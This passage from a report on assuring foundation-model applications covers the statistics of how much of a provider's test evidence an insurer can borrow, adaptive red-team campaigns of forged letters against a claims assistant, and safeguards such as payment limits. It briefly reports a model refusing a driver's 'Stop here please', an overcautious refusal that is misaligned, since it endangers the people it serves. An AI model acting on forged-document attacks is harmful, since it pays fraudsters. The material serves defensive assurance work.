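If 2% of forged letters fall outside the assumptions and attacks succeed in 1% of the rest, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3%. If 20% fall outside, the limit is about 21%. The insurer may therefore learn more by finding out how many letters fit the assumptions than by looking for a model with a failure rate of 0.5%.

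Bensalem and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how to estimate these probabilities from runs that are not independent, or how far a contract still holds once conditions have drifted from those in which the application was tested. Extending the contracts to several agents working together is also an open problem.

### Car parts designed before the car

Car suppliers develop chips and software before they know which vehicles will use them. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) quotes the standard's definition, under which manufacturers may use the part in different systems "when the validity of its assumptions can be established during integration".

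ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electronics industry association, explains how this works for software. The supplier guesses which safety requirements a future car will place on the part, develops and tests the part to meet them, and writes a safety manual. The manual lists the assumed requirements and the assumptions of use, which are the conditions the rest of the car must satisfy. The company that integrates the part must then:

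- verify that the assumed requirements match those of its own system
- ensure that the system meets the assumptions of use
- reject the part or add safety measures if either check fails
- deal separately with any safety requirement that the part does not cover
- follow the safety manual, or justify every departure from it.

The chip maker Microchip likewise requires the integrator to verify and fulfil all the assumptions of use for its components. Because of the supplier's tests, the carmaker doesn't have to test the inside of the chip, but it does have to carry out a list of extra checks. ZVEI warns that buyers easily overlook this work.

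One of ZVEI's examples shows why the checks matter. Software that locks a car's steering column must not engage the lock while the car is moving. Even error-free software can lock the wheel at full speed if it receives a false speed reading of zero, so ZVEI adds a check on the speed signal, outside the locking software. The insurer's payment limits follow the same principle.

Language models do not fit this scheme well, for several reasons.

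The supplier of a car part can describe nearly everything the part might encounter. *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024) says that suppliers should verify a part for all possible configurations of its parameters or explain why they did not. Nobody can test a foundation model with every possible system prompt, because a system prompt can contain any text.

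ISO 26262 also deals mainly with malfunctions. ZVEI writes that software, unlike hardware, does not fail with a certain probability, because a fault either violates a safety requirement or it doesn't. A language model can answer a question correctly and then get the same question wrong, even though nothing in it has broken. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) noted that machine learning can create hazards without a malfunction. Another car standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards and suits language models better. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains that under this standard, the supplier documents a part's weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, and the carmaker confirms that the supplier's assumptions hold in the whole vehicle.

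A model also has many abilities that an application doesn't need. Under ISO 26262, the integrator should keep unneeded functions of a part from running, and ZVEI suggests removing the code or checking that the application never calls it. The claims assistant doesn't need the model's knowledge of poisons, but the insurer cannot remove that knowledge from a hosted model and can only rely on refusals and filters, which sometimes fail.

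Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tried to build a safety argument for a system that turns a driver's spoken commands into instructions for the car. They gave 30 commands to each of four models. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused, while the other three models issued the command to stop. A provider would normally count a refusal as a safe result, but in a moving car it can be dangerous. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took up to 105 seconds to act on a spoken command, which is too slow for steering. Thirty commands are too few to show how often such failures happen, and newer models have since replaced all four. Still, the experiment shows that a carmaker can't assume a response considered safe in a chat window is also safe in a car.

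Feakins and colleagues also found that a carmaker could not fill some gaps in the argument on its own, because it does not control the model's training data or development. Chip buyers get a safety manual written for this purpose, but AI providers do not yet offer developers anything as complete.

### How many tests does a provider's result save?

The insurer first has to decide what failure rate it can tolerate. If it expects 1,000 forged letters a year, each requesting €500, a failure rate of 1% would cost about €5,000 a year. Suppose it can accept that loss and wants to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%.

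If each test has an independent chance *p* of failing, the chance that *n* tests in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of exactly 1%, the insurer needs enough tests to make a clean run unlikely:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The insurer therefore needs 299 clean tests, or 473 tests if the plan allows for one failure. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, it would need 2,995 clean tests.

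The provider's 1,000 clean tests could replace some of these. Medical statisticians face the same question when they want to use an old trial to make a new one smaller. One of their methods, the power prior, gives the old data a weight *a* between 0 (ignore it) and 1 (count it in full). *From priors to performance* (2026) explains that *n₀* old observations are then worth approximately *a* × *n₀* new ones. As a rough rule, the insurer needs:

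n + a × 1,000 ≥ 299

| Weight of the provider's tests | What 1,000 tests count for | Clean tests the insurer still needs | Failure rate that the insurer's own tests rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 299 | Above 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 199 | Above 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 99 | Above 3.0% |
| 0.29 | 290 | 9 | Above 28% |
| 0.3 | 300 | 0 | None |

The insurer's own 199 tests show that the rate is below about 1.5%, and adding the provider's tests at a weight of 0.1 lowers that limit modestly, to 1%. At a weight of 0.3, the insurer could claim with the same 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% without running any tests of its own. That claim would depend almost entirely on the weight, and if nobody can justify choosing 0.3 over 0.1, the stated confidence means very little.

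Experts struggle to choose sensible values for such weights because, in many methods, the required sample size changes very unevenly with the weight. *Bayesian sample size determination using robust commensurate priors with interpretable discrepancy weights* (Whitehead, Wason and colleagues, 2024) points out this problem and proposes weights that represent the probability that the old data are irrelevant to the new trial. The insurer's staff could at least discuss how likely it is that, for instance, a test on English emails is irrelevant to German repair bills.

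A fixed weight also becomes less plausible as the provider runs more tests. With 10,000 clean tests, a weight of 0.03 would be enough to eliminate the insurer's testing, even though the extra tests would not make the provider's documents more like the insurer's. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) proves that when old and new data come from different distributions, there is a limit to how much evidence one should borrow, however large the old study was. For a single failure rate, the limit is 1/(2D), where *D* measures how much the two distributions differ. If the true failure rate were 0.2% in the provider's test and 1% in the claims assistant, the provider's tests could count for at most about 60 to 100 of the insurer's, depending on the direction in which one measures *D*. This limit is meant to make predictions accurate, not to give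 a safe upper bound on the failure rate, and the insurer could not calculate *D* without first estimating its own failure rate.

The only good way to justify a weight is therefore to test the application. Some versions of the power prior automatically lower the weight when old and new results conflict. But when failures are rare, a few tests will seldom reveal a conflict. If the assistant's true failure rate were 3%, three times the insurer's limit, 50 tests would still find no failures about 22% of the time.

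Makers of self-driving cars have a similar problem when they move a vehicle to a new area after many accident-free miles elsewhere. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) combines new evidence with a weighted share of the old, rather than starting again from zero or counting all the old miles. This requires good reason to believe that the new area is no more dangerous than the old one. The insurer would have trouble giving such a reason, since its assistant pays out money and many of its letters are in a language the provider may not have tested.

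#### When tests are not independent

The figure of 299 assumes that each test is a fresh draw. Test writers often produce many letters from a few templates, and if the assistant resists one, it will probably resist the others. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the same warning about invoices from a single supplier. Kaur uses a standard correction:

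effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of tests per template and *ρ* measures how strongly results from the same template agree. If the insurer writes ten letters from each of 30 templates and *ρ* is 0.1, the 300 letters provide only about as much information as 158 independent tests. Adding more templates would be better than writing more letters from each.

Adaptive attackers violate the assumption of independence even more, because they choose each attempt after seeing how the last one failed. A tester who sends 299 letters this way has run one campaign, so Kaur counts each campaign as a single trial. Each campaign uses a different tester or random seed and carries nothing over from earlier ones. Real fraudsters do not act independently either. If one letter works, its author will send it again and perhaps sell it, so even a low average failure rate can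 lead to a large loss within days.

Running 299 full campaigns would be expensive, but a few can be informative if they break unsafe systems much more often than acceptable ones. In Kaur's example, a campaign breaks an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One campaign that fails to break the system then divides the odds that it is unsafe by nine (0.9/0.1), and two failures divide them by 81. If the campaign broke acceptable systems 85% of the time, one failure would divide the odds by only 1.5. The insurer could estimate how often the campaign breaks an unsafe system by running it against a copy of its assistant that it had deliberately made vulnerable. Estimating how often the campaign breaks an acceptable system is harder, because the insurer would need a system that it already knew to be acceptable.

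#### When two protections fail together

The rough formula for the probability of harm multiplies the chance that the model fails by the chance that nothing else stops the result. Suppose the insurer adds a fraud detector behind the model and tests each one separately, with 299 clean results for each. The two 1% limits can't simply be multiplied to give a joint failure rate of 0.01%, because a letter that looks genuine enough to get past the model may get past the detector for the same reason. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a conservative rule that allows for any such dependence. For 598 clean component tests in total, the rule gives a limit of about 0.5%, which is 50 times as high as 0.01% and no better than the limit from 598 clean tests of the whole system.

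A fixed payment limit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on judging whether a letter is genuine. Huang tested a similar idea on the telecoms runs, using a simple rule that checked each call to restore a line before the software carried it out. The rule would have rejected all 30 forbidden restorations. Such a check can guarantee that forbidden actions are blocked only if every relevant call passes through it, and it can't make the agent perform a required action.

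### The insurer's completed assessment

The insurer can now go through its five hazards and decide for each how much to take from the provider.

| Hazard | What the insurer relies on | Condition most in doubt | What the insurer tests | What triggers a retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | The provider's misuse tests, trained refusals and filters | Inputs within the tested range: German is not among the tested languages | A small set of harmful and innocent requests in German | New model version, system prompt or filter settings |
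| Intruder in the provider's servers | The provider's security controls and independent audits | Still current: an audit covers a past period | Storage and permissions of its own access keys; switching to a backup model | A reported break-in, a lapsed audit or a new hosting company |
| Forged letter triggers a payment | Security rankings, to choose a model; published failure rates at a low weight | Strength of the attacker; inputs and tools within the tested range | Forged letters and adaptive campaigns against the whole assistant; every payment limit | New model, prompt, scanner or payment tool; a new attack technique; any successful forgery |
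| Wrong answer about cover | Nothing, beyond general accuracy results when choosing a model | The harm was tested: the provider has not seen the policies | Questions with answers from the policy terms, for policies with different dates | New policy terms, search tool, prompt or model |
| One customer's file shown to another | The provider's separation between companies | The harm was tested: the provider does not separate the insurer's own customers | Attempts to reach other customers' files from a test account | Changes to login, file storage, search or the assistant's memory |

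The insurer's small test only checks whether the model still refuses requests for dangerous instructions in German and with the insurer's own prompt. It can't rule out very rare failures. Kaur calculates that it would take about 300,000 tests without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, and neither the insurer nor the provider is likely to run that many for each kind of harm. For the rarest and worst harms, the provider needs other evidence, such as an expert's judgement of whether the model has the dangerous knowledge.

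For the forged letter, the insurer has to decide how much money it can afford to lose. Suppose it lets the assistant pay out at most €3,000 a day in total without a human signature, and staff review these payments once a week. Even if every attack on the model succeeded, the insurer could lose at most €21,000 before a review. If it can afford that loss, it can launch the assistant with a rough estimate of the failure rate and improve the estimate later. The drawback is that honest customers have to wait for a human signature once the daily limit is reached, and an attacker could use up the limit on purpose.

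The insurer should record which evidence supports which conclusion, so that it knows what to repeat after a change. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a payment provider that changes its access policy. With such a record, a company can identify the guarantees that depended on the old policy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) expresses the hope that companies could then replace a foundation model and re-establish only the affected guarantees, instead of recertifying the whole system. After a model change, the insurer would still have to repeat nearly every test that involves the model's answers, but its tests of payment limits, logins and access keys would remain valid.

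### Testing by provider and developer together

Some of these doubts would disappear if the provider and the developer planned their tests together. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose this for modified models. The provider would test the original model with standard benchmarks and publish the results, and the developer would test its own version in the setting where people will use it. The proposal also includes running the same tests on both versions and comparing the results.

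One of Hacker and Holweg's examples is a chatbot, derived from a foundation model, that decides whether customers qualify for car insurance and discriminates against some of them. If the original model discriminates in the same way, its provider is responsible. If only the modified version does, the modification caused the discrimination and the developer is responsible. They would apply this reasoning to duties under the AI Act and, in most cases, to liability. The comparison requires access to the original model, so they propose a voluntary store of unmodified versions. If a provider had not deposited its model there, a new law could presume that the original was at fault unless the provider proved otherwise.

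The comparison works best for fine-tuning, because the original and fine-tuned models can answer the same questions. It would be much less useful for assessing the insurer's assistant. The model on its own has neither the policy documents nor the payment tool, so it can't give the wrong answer from an outdated policy or pay out on a forged letter. If the model handles a simplified version of the task well but the assistant fails, the fault may lie in the insurer's documents, its search tool or the way the model combines them.

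Comparing two versions also takes many more tests than checking one. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. If each test cost €10 to write and grade, the insurer would pay about €3,000 for the 299 tests that check its own assistant and nearly €74,000 to test whether a modification had doubled the risk. Using the same prompts for both models would reduce the cost, since the insurer would write each prompt only once and could compare the two models' answers to it.

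Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that small firms may lack the expertise and money for their full approach. For small firms that mainly customise existing models, they suggest a lighter version with a structured review of possible consequences, codes of practice and standard documentation templates. But they stress that a small firm's liability generally stays the same. A firm could therefore follow the lighter version fully and still have to pay for a harm that a full test would have found.

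If each of the 18,000 organisations building on OpenAI's models through Microsoft in late 2023 had asked for one day of a provider specialist's time, the work would have taken about 80 working years. Providers could instead share the work with whole industries. For example, an association of insurers could collect realistic forged letters in several languages, and the provider could attack a sample claims assistant with tools it does not want to publish. Each insurer would then have a test result much closer to its own application and could justify giving that result more weight, though it would still have to test its own documents and payment limits.

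An independent body would have to keep the letters confidential, since fraudsters could copy them and a provider could train its model to recognise them. Both sides would also need to agree in advance on who may see the results. A joint test that identifies the cause of a failure can be used as evidence in court, so a company that expects to be blamed has a reason not to take part.
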